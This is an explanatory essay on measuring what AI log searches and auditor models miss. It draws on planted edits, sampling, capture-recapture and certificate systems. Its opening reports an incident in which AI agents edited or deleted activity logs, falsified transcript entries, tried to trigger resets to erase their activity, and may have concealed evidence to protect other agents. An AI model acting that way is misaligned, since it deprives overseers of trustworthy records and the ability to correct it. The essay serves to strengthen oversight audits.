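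Another problem with using GPT-5.6 Sol was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they say they could not rule out that it lied undetected. If it did leave out evidence to protect other agents, searching again with the same model would probably miss the same evidence, so a different company's model would be a better choice for a second search.

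### Did any agent edit its own log?

The answer depends on which log is meant. Agents edited or deleted activity logs that they could reach from inside their working environments, though they often realised that these files were not the source of the transcripts. They also falsified some new entries in the real transcripts, as described above. The investigators did not find an agent that had changed earlier entries in its real transcript.

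All the false outputs they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler alterations and found none, but a successful one might be undetectable from the transcript. They argue that the gap between these tests and well-hidden tampering is large, so they would expect to see some attempts in between. The argument is sensible, but it depends partly on the same model-run sweeps to find those intermediate attempts.

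Some agents also tried to trigger a reset of their environment, which would have erased recent activity from their transcripts. The transcripts might therefore not show a successful reset, so messages on the board, which survived resets, were more useful evidence than another reading of the transcripts. The board showed a long history of failed attempts, which made the investigators relatively confident that no agent had succeeded by 13 July.

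### Which negative conclusions the scope permits

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. A question can easily cover more than those transcripts do. This table gives the replies that the findings seem to justify.

| Question | What the investigators had | Justified reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did any of these agents alert a human? | A sweep of all the transcripts, with no case found | None found in these transcripts |
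| Did agents change earlier transcript entries by 13 July? | No successful case seen, but the transcripts have gaps | None found, and unlikely |
| Did they do so after 13 July? | No relevant transcripts, and OpenAI reported further break-ins | Unknown |
| Did agents delete messages from the main board? | Only failed attempts seen, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access | Unlikely, but not ruled out |
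| Did agents exchange messages between 27 June and 5 July? | One transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI erased the earlier board | Unknown |
| Was the incident part of a wider pattern? | Outside the agreed scope | Unknown |

None of these replies is a certified negative. To get one, the reviewer would have to ask a narrower question that a program could answer from the files alone, such as whether a particular phrase appears anywhere in the recorded text.

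In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) is careful to write only that the team "did not see" agents successfully edit the real transcripts, and he gives the dates the transcripts cover. A heading in the full report states without qualification that agents did not attempt to notify humans. The text below it explains that this finding came from a sweep of the available transcripts, but someone who reads only the headings could take it as a fact about every agent in the incident.

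The investigators also relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign to the contrary. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The report states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted.

### Filling in a link that the log doesn't contain

In the Hugging Face case, nobody had a complete answer key. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one for a smaller task in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*. They took 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. For each case, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both with extra reasoning turned off, to trace the source of a value in an agent's action, such as an account number.

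In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The agent's saved explanation cited its source as "in-3". The log showed that the account number appeared in the bill, but only a separate table showed that "in-3" referred to the bill. Without the table, a reader of the log could only guess the connection.

Without the table, the correct reply in 28 of the 64 cases was that the evidence was insufficient.

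| Model and evidence | Correctly abstained | Correct and supported | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 |

Without the table, Sonnet correctly identified every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. But it claimed to know which record the agent had cited in 26 of the 28 cases where the log did not show this. Of those 26 claims, 22 matched the complete record, as did 12 of Luna's 21 claims. A test that checked only the final answer would have marked these matching claims correct.

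The two models also made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases. A reviewer who treated their agreement as confirmation would still have had no evidence, because both models were guessing. A short conventional program, given the same material, answered or abstained correctly every time.

The other 36 cases are closer to the reviewer's question, because a definite negative was justified even without the table. In 18, the agent's explanation had no citation field, and in the other 18, no record could both contain the value and be cited, for instance because the value appeared in no earlier record. Luna gave the right negative in 31 of the 36 and Sonnet in 24. Sonnet gave an unsupported source in only two of its 12 errors. In the other ten, it presumably either abstained unnecessarily or confused the two kinds of negative.

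Sonnet therefore claimed more than the log supported when a link was missing, and often failed to give a negative answer when the log did support one. Adding the table raised its score on these 36 cases only from 24 to 25. The cases come from only 13 tasks in one simulated environment, and each model answered each version once, so the rates may differ on other logs. Yun and colleagues removed the table deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack such links.

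### One auditor or five

A reviewer who doubts one model's "not found" could ask several models. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what using several models adds when they look for defects in tests of AI agents. The models read each test's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software setup. These are much shorter than a long log, but here too a model that reports no defect may have missed one.

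Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks, and the researchers divided these revisions into 24 issues. Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of the issues (54.2%), the most of any of the five models. GPT-5.4 found 12, Gemini 3.0 Flash 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8. Combined, the five models found 20 different issues (83.3%).

Combining the models helped a great deal, but less than it would have if their misses had been independent. Multiplying the five miss rates gives an expected miss rate of about 5%, or about one of the 24 issues, but the group missed four. Some issues, such as those that depended on conventions of the field, were evidently hard for all the models. Under a looser standard that accepted findings in the right area, the group found 23 of the 24 issues, but so did Gemini 3.0 Flash alone.

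The gain in recall also meant more findings to review. Opus reported 66 findings, and the five models together reported 383, including duplicates. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort through the 272 that did not match an issue the experts had listed. Many were minor warnings, but some pointed to likely defects that the experts had missed. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples, and all five models reported this but the experts had not. The 83.3% therefore measures recall against the experts' incomplete list.

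On a second set of tasks, ScienceAgentBench, the group found 11 of 12 confirmed defects. This recall figure is circular because the list of 12 came from the researchers' own auditing process, so a defect that the process never detected could not count as a miss. Showing the models programs that agents had written for the tasks raised the number of listed defects found from 10 to 11 for Opus and from 7 to 10 for GPT-5.4. Evidence from actual runs can therefore reveal defects that are not apparent from the written material.

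### What an audit with no finding means

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor on the records of several agents working together in simulated companies. They studied failures that arise between agents. For example, several customer-service agents may each pay a customer a permitted amount, but the total exceeds the company's limit.

The auditor is a language model that reads a record of the messages and actions and reports any failure, citing the steps that support it. The researchers tested four models as the auditor on 100 records, 44 of which contained a known failure of a predefined kind. The last column gives the estimated factor by which a reply of "no finding" reduces the odds that a record contains a failure of that kind.

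| Auditor | Known failures missed | No finding on the other records | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 44 | 23 of 56 | at least 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 44 | 28 of 56 | at least 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 44 | 34 of 56 | about 9 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 26 of 44 | 46 of 56 | about 1.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek missed none of 44 failures, but their true miss rates could still be as high as about 6.6%, so their estimates use that limit. All four models followed the same audit procedure, yet when Grok reported no failure, that was barely evidence that there was none. A reviewer therefore can't assume that recall measured for one model applies to another given the same instructions.

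Ma and colleagues then gave the GPT-5.6 Sol auditor 100 records from an outside collection, produced by seven other systems for running agents together. It filed 29 findings, and because a record can have more than one, at least 71 records had none. Of the researchers' own records, only 23 out of 100 had no findings.

The difference could have several causes. The outside records may contain fewer failures between agents. They may contain errors by a single agent, which this auditor was not mainly looking for. Some may lack the information needed to decide, and the framework's rules then leave the matter unassessed. Or the auditor may miss more failures in unfamiliar records than in those from the simulated companies the researchers designed the procedure for.

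The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that all 29 findings were correct and each concerned a different record. If the auditor had 100% recall, the other 71 records would contain no such failures. At 50% recall, it would have missed another 29 failures, about two for every five of those records. The outside collection includes annotations of failures, which the researchers withheld from the auditor. If a record without findings has an annotated failure between agents, the auditor probably missed it.

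All 95 pieces of evidence behind the 29 findings pointed to a real step and quoted it exactly, but the records with no findings came with no citations. If an auditor had to list the rules it tested and the steps it read for each rule, the reviewer would have something to inspect even when the auditor found nothing.

*EAIR* also includes a well-supported "no". After the researchers changed the customer-service system, they ran it 20 more times and calculated the payments from a complete ledger. None of the totals exceeded the company's limit. But when the auditor read the same 20 records without being told what to look for, it filed findings on nine of them. The researchers classed five as related risks, three as operational failures and one as an unproven lead. The ledger therefore supports a "no" only on whether the payment limit was broken.

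## Methods for measuring what a log search misses

In the earlier example, each of 1,000 transcripts had a 0.1% chance of containing an edit, and an empty result left an 18% chance that the search had missed an edit. That figure is based on the assumption that the search detects 80% of edits. To measure the search's actual recall, the reviewer needs some edits whose locations are already known.

### Planting known edits

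The reviewer can pick 60 transcripts at random from the log, copy them and insert one edit into each copy. The model then searches the copies with the same instructions and settings as in the original search. A planted edit counts as found only if the model points to the right passage, because it might flag the transcript for some other reason. Running the search on the unaltered versions of the same 60 transcripts shows how often the model raises a false alarm.

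If the model finds 48 of the 60 edits, its measured recall is 80%. A different set of 60 would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval shows which values of the true recall are reasonably compatible with the result. For a share p found among n planted edits, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from 68% to 88%. The chance that the search of the real log missed an edit is therefore 27% at the low end of the interval and 11% at the high end, rather than exactly 18%. Planting 240 edits and finding 192 would narrow the chance of a miss to between 14% and 23%.

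The reviewer needs many planted edits to establish a low remaining probability. As calculated earlier, lowering that probability from 18% to below 2% requires a recall of about 98%. A model that found all 60 planted edits could still be missing almost 5% of edits, so the reviewer would need about 150 planted edits, all found, to show 98% recall with 95% confidence.

The interval allows for the small number of planted edits, but not for the possibility that they are easier to find than real ones. Suppose the 60 edits were of three kinds, with these results:

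| Planted edit | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One command deletes lines from the log | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| A script overwrites lines in the log | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| The agent changes the log over several separate steps | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The overall figure is still 80%. But if agents always edit their logs over several steps, recall is 55% and the chance of a missed edit is 36%. If the reviewer had planted only single-command edits, the search would have appeared to miss nothing. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a sweep for real alterations also missed some of the more complex ones.

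The planted edits should also vary in position, transcript length and wording. Recall can fall in the middle of a text or as the text grows, so a test with 60 edits near the start of short transcripts would overestimate recall. Wording should vary because a search can succeed by recognising a particular phrase. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe their own search for transcripts in which an agent had refused its task. Their first program looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it missed refusals in other words. A test using only refusals that contained "sorry" would not have revealed those misses.

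Each planted edit should be consistent with the rest of its transcript. If a later step prints the log and the deleted lines are still there, the model may notice that contradiction instead of the edit. A real edit by an agent might leave no such contradiction.

### Validating the search

Dubois and colleagues describe a general procedure for checking a scanner, their term for any automated method of detecting a pattern in logs. The researcher runs the scanner, selects a varied set of transcripts, obtains correct labels for them and compares those labels with the scanner's output. The set should include every category the scanner can return. If a category is rare or missing, they suggest collecting more data or making synthetic examples, as planting does. They also recommend that the people labelling the transcripts not know the scanner's answers or what result the researcher expects.

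Their refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether a transcript contained a refusal. This result is weak evidence of how well a search for log edits would work, because the researchers describe refusals as relatively objective to classify, and an agent has no particular reason to hide one.

They also reviewed the scanner's mistakes, refined one of its definitions and reran the scanner on the same validation set. This is a reasonable way to improve a scanner, but the second score may be too high because the new definition was written with those cases in mind. A reviewer should therefore use some planted edits to improve the instructions and keep others to measure recall.

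Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the model changes, since models may respond differently to the same instructions. They used 25% of the data for validation in their example but list the right size as an open question. For a null finding, the reviewer can choose how many edits to plant based on the width of the interval needed.

In their example, they removed empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. This makes sense when comparing how well models perform, but it would be risky in a search for log edits. A transcript could be incomplete because an agent deleted part of its log, so the reviewer should search those transcripts too, or at least report how many the search left out.

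### Reading a sample of the transcripts judged clean

People can also check the search by reading some of the transcripts where it found nothing. Dubois and colleagues recommend this whenever a scanner reports only positive cases, because checking its reports alone would never reveal a false negative.

Suppose people read 300 of the 1,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and find no edit. If a share p of all the transcripts contained an edit, the chance of drawing 300 without any would be about (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. By the rule of three, if n random cases include no positives, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true share is about 3/n.

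The rule gives an upper limit of 10 transcripts with an edit. It assumes that the sample is a small part of the collection, but people have read 30% of this one. An exact calculation lowers the limit to 8. A random sample of 300 would miss every transcript with an edit 5.7% of the time if there were 8 of them, and 4.0% of the time if there were 9.

Sampling is a poor way to rule out a single event. If only one of the 1,000 transcripts contained an edit, people would have to read 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

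The limit of 8 doesn't depend on the prior or on the model's recall. A reviewer who accepts both can also use the sample to refine the earlier estimate. A search with 80% recall leaves an expected 0.2 missed edits in the collection. Reading 30% of the transcripts and finding no missed edits reduces the expected number to 0.14, and the chance of at least one missed edit falls from 18% to 13%.

Both calculations assume that people notice every edit they read, which they may not. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared how well people and language models chose studies for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. From titles and abstracts alone, one expert and a team of four trained assistants each kept 82% to 83% of the 316 studies that later proved eligible. An edit in a log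 may be easier to recognise than a relevant abstract, but if the people reading the 300 transcripts caught 80% of edits, up to 10 could remain instead of 8.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a court case. They read a random sample of the documents the review left unread to estimate elusion, the share of those unread documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, which led to an "odd fixation" on that number.

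Low elusion does not imply high recall. Suppose a search finds 500 relevant documents and leaves 100,000 unread. A sample of 2,399 of the unread documents contains 12 relevant ones, so elusion is only 0.5%. But 0.5% of 100,000 is 500 missed documents, so the search found only half of the relevant documents. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.29% to 0.87%, so recall could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) likewise argues that samples of 385 or 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

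AI logs make this worse, because the events a reviewer cares about may be so rare that even a search that finds nothing has very low elusion. The sample also can't measure recall if neither the search nor the sample's readers found an edit, because recall is then zero divided by zero. Planted edits avoid this problem.

The reviewer can find more misses for the same amount of reading by choosing transcripts where a miss is more likely, such as very long ones or those the model was unsure about. Finding no missed edits there would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show how many were missed in the other transcripts. To estimate the total, the reviewer has to sample at random from every group and scale up each group's count separately. If the reviewer reads half of the 100 longest transcripts and a tenth of the other 900, each missed edit found among the longest counts as two, and each one found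 among the others counts as ten.

### Comparing two independent searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply this method, called capture–recapture, to two people searching for the same items. If the searchers find A and B items, with C in common, the estimated total is AB/C, and the number both missed is:

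(A − C)(B − C) / C

Suppose one search finds 20 log edits and another finds 18, with 12 found by both. Together they found 26 different edits. The formula estimates a total of 30, including 4 that neither search found.

The second search found 12 of the 20 edits that the first search found, which suggests a recall of 60%. If it also found 60% of all edits, the 18 edits it found imply a total of 30.

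The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Webster and Kemp also derive an exact average, assuming that every possible total was equally likely beforehand and that each search stopped after a set number of finds. In this example, the average is 6.3 missed edits, with a standard deviation of 4.8.

The method can use more than two searches. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) counts how many documents exactly one reviewer found, how many exactly two found, and so on, then uses these counts to estimate how many they all missed.

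All of Webster and Kemp's estimates assume that every item is equally likely to be found. If 30 edits are easy to spot and another 20 are too well disguised for either search to detect, the overlap reflects only the easy ones, and the estimated total will be about 30 instead of 50.

The screening study shows how large this error can be. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on the same 1,131 records with nominally identical settings. The runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one of them kept. Each run kept about 261 of the 316 eligible studies, so both must have kept about 246 of the same ones. Capture–recapture would estimate that about one eligible study was missed by both runs, from (15 × 14)/246, but the actual number was about 40.

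If their misses had been independent, the two runs would have had only about 10 misses in common. The true number may be above 40, because Figalová and colleagues checked the full text only of studies kept by at least one of the screenings used to select studies. They would not have counted an eligible study that all of those screenings rejected.

For the reviewer's log search, a low estimate from two runs of one model is therefore weak evidence. Using two different methods is better, but if both find nothing, the formula again gives zero divided by zero. The reviewer could still test both methods on planted edits, where the true total is known, to find out how often they miss the same edits.

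### Answering only with complete evidence

Measured recall describes a search on average, and doesn't show whether it found the evidence needed for a particular answer. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, present a search system called CERTIFY that works out what facts an answer requires and looks for each one separately. In CROWN-QA's certificates, the model itself judged whether the evidence was sufficient. Here a program decides, in these steps:

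1. A language model splits the question into requirements before seeing any evidence.
2. The system searches for each requirement in turn, using the answers it has already found, and fetches up to 20 passages.
3. The model reads one passage at a time and reports whether it meets that requirement.
4. A further check rejects passages about the wrong person or thing, for example someone with a similar name.
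5. The program applies rules such as "if both dates are known, compare them" until nothing new follows. It allows an answer only if the required facts lead to one.

When the system answers, it returns a certificate that lists the passages it used and shows how they lead to the answer. When it abstains, it names the requirement it could not meet.

One question is whether the director of *Je Fais Le Mort* or the director of *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine* was born later. To answer it, the system has to find both directors and their birth dates. When Zhang and Sun deleted the evidence for one date, CERTIFY abstained and identified the missing item as "When was Jean-Paul Salomé born?" Search-R1, the trained search agent described earlier, still gave an answer.

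Zhang and Sun tested CERTIFY on pairs of questions, one with its evidence intact and one with a necessary fact deleted from the collection. Complex questions made up 29% of the pairs. When a necessary fact was missing, CERTIFY answered 5.8% of these complex questions, compared with 79.0% for Search-R1. This table covers all the pairs from two of the question sets. The abstention rates on intact evidence follow from their published figures.

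| Measure | CERTIFY, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Search-R1, 2WikiMultiHopQA | CERTIFY, MuSiQue | Search-R1, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered with evidence deleted | 8.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% | 81.5% |
| Abstained with evidence intact | 20% | 3% | 62% | 10% |
| Model calls per answerable question | 17 | 4 | 22 | 4 |

CERTIFY avoids most unsupported answers, but it uses four to six times as many model calls and often abstains when the evidence is present. Its abstentions multiply the odds that the evidence is missing by about 4.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.5 on MuSiQue. Search-R1 abstains much less often on MuSiQue, but its abstentions there are slightly more informative, multiplying the odds by about 1.9.

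The difference between the question sets comes partly from retrieval. The system fetched all the necessary passages for 95% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 53% of those in MuSiQue. Zhang and Sun's proof that the decision is sound assumes that the requirements are right and that each passage states the fact the model attributes to it. The proof that the system won't abstain for lack of evidence also assumes that retrieval worked. An unmet requirement can therefore mean the fact is absent or the search missed it.

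This makes CERTIFY better suited to supporting a positive answer than a "no". A certificate for "no agent edited its log" would need a separate requirement for each of the 1,000 transcripts, such as "the model read transcript 417 to the end and found no edit". A single unread transcript would then block the answer. Zhang and Sun did not test such requirements.

### A record of what the search covered

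*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to certifying a negative. It studies whether agents that share information carry out their duties, such as cancelling an order after someone withdraws approval for it. If the log shows no cancellation, the agent may have failed to cancel the order, or the cancellation may be missing from the log. The paper's system, CAVERT, can therefore return "undetermined" as well as "violation" or "no violation".

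To establish that an agent did not do something, CAVERT has a model review the log one page at a time and keeps a record of the search. The record contains:

- the ID of every event the search covered
- the number of pages and how many the model finished reviewing
- the result for each page
- the event that marks the deadline for the action

A program accepts a negative result only if the record covers all the supplied text, every page has a negative result and the deadline event exists. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented log of four events, in which an agent approves a supplier based on an unverified assumption. The model finds no later correction on the only page, so the program returns "violation". When they change the number of finished pages from one to zero, the program returns "undetermined".

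The record shows that the model returned a result for each page, but not that the result was right. If the model overlooks a correction on a page it has finished, the record looks complete, so the reviewer still has to measure recall.

Reading everything supplied also doesn't show that everything was recorded. A log's final entry shows when recording stopped, but the software may have failed to record some actions before then. Yu and colleagues set six conditions for treating a period as fully observed:

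- The log records all the relevant channels.
- It records which events depended on which.
- The order of events is reliable.
- It is clear what each agent could see.
- The deadline is known.
- Recording continued until the deadline.

If any of these is false or unknown, an empty search can't establish that the agent failed to act.

They used 398 pairs of runs to test how much such evidence matters. In each pair, one run fulfilled a duty and the other violated it. The researchers removed one kind of evidence from the records, such as whether a message arrived or whether a repair was still in effect at the deadline. This raised the number of pairs with identical records from 4 to 328, so no reader could have told the runs in those pairs apart. Restoring the evidence made 321 of the 328 pairs distinguishable again. Because the researchers chose what to remove, the experiment doesn't show how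 often real logs have such gaps.

A rule for incomplete records also doesn't guarantee that a system will follow the evidence correctly. In another test, Yu and colleagues deleted several kinds of evidence from 180 records. After the deletions, the right verdict for 76 of the records was "undetermined", but CAVERT still returned "no violation" for 25 of those.

The reviewer can test whether the logging software records edits by staging harmless ones in the agents' working environment while the software is running. Inserting edits into finished transcripts tests only the search. If the software recorded 57 of 60 staged edits (95%) and the search finds 80% of recorded edits, overall recall is 76%. Staged edits would not reveal recording failures that occur only when an agent interferes with the logging software.

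### Reporting a null finding

A useful report of a null finding gives readers enough detail to repeat the search and recalculate the result. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* recommends that a search produce a receipt listing the search terms, the number of records, the results, whether the output was complete, and a hash of the files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so readers can compare hashes to check whether the files have changed.

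The essay also recommends a positive control, which is a search for a record known to exist, using the same filters. In its four-record example, a search for "alpha" returns nothing. To check that result, the user searches for "beta" in the same channel on the same day, which must return the one matching record. This check would have exposed the faulty chat query described at the start, but one successful control doesn't measure recall.

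Here is an invented report on the 1,000 transcripts. In this version, the model could not finish 30 of them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did any agent change or delete an earlier entry in its own log between 1 and 30 September 2026? |
| Scope | All 1,000 transcripts that the logging software saved for that period, including incomplete runs; file hashes attached |
| Unread parts | 30 transcripts: 18 exceeded the model's limit and 12 model calls failed |
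| Query | "List every command that changed or deleted an earlier entry in this agent's log, and quote it." One call per transcript, no filters, all output saved |
| Model | Name, version, settings and date of the search |
| Result | No edits found in the 970 transcripts read |
| Measured recall | 48 of 60 planted edits found: 80% (95% interval 68% to 88%); three kinds of edit, at random positions |
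| Human check | 300 of the 970 transcripts, chosen at random: no edits found |
| Recording | The software records commands run through the agents' tools; nobody tested whether it misses any |
| Remaining probability | 15% that at least one recorded edit is present (10% to 22%), if one edit per 1,000 transcripts was expected beforehand |
| Reply | None found; could not determine whether there were any |

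The remaining probability depends on the expected number of missed edits. With one edit expected per 1,000 transcripts, the 30 unread ones contribute 0.03. The 970 that the model read would contribute 0.97 × 0.2, or 0.194, but people read 300 of them and found nothing, which lowers the contribution to 0.134. The total is 0.164, so the chance of at least one missed edit is 1 − e^(−0.164), or 15%. This assumes that edits occur independently and that people noticed every edit in the transcripts they read. The range of 10% to 22% reflects only the uncertainty in measured recall.

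Readers with a different prior can multiply the 0.164 by the number of edits they expected. Someone who expected 0.1 edits in the collection gets a 1.6% chance that one remains, and someone who expected 3 gets 39%. Under the earlier rule, which allows "absent" only below 2%, the first could accept that answer, but the second should keep looking.

By this calculation, a better search of the 970 transcripts would lower the 15% more than extending the same search to the 30 unread ones, if neither found anything. Extending the search would lower it to 13%. Searching the 970 with 95% recall would lower it to about 6%, even with the 30 left unread.
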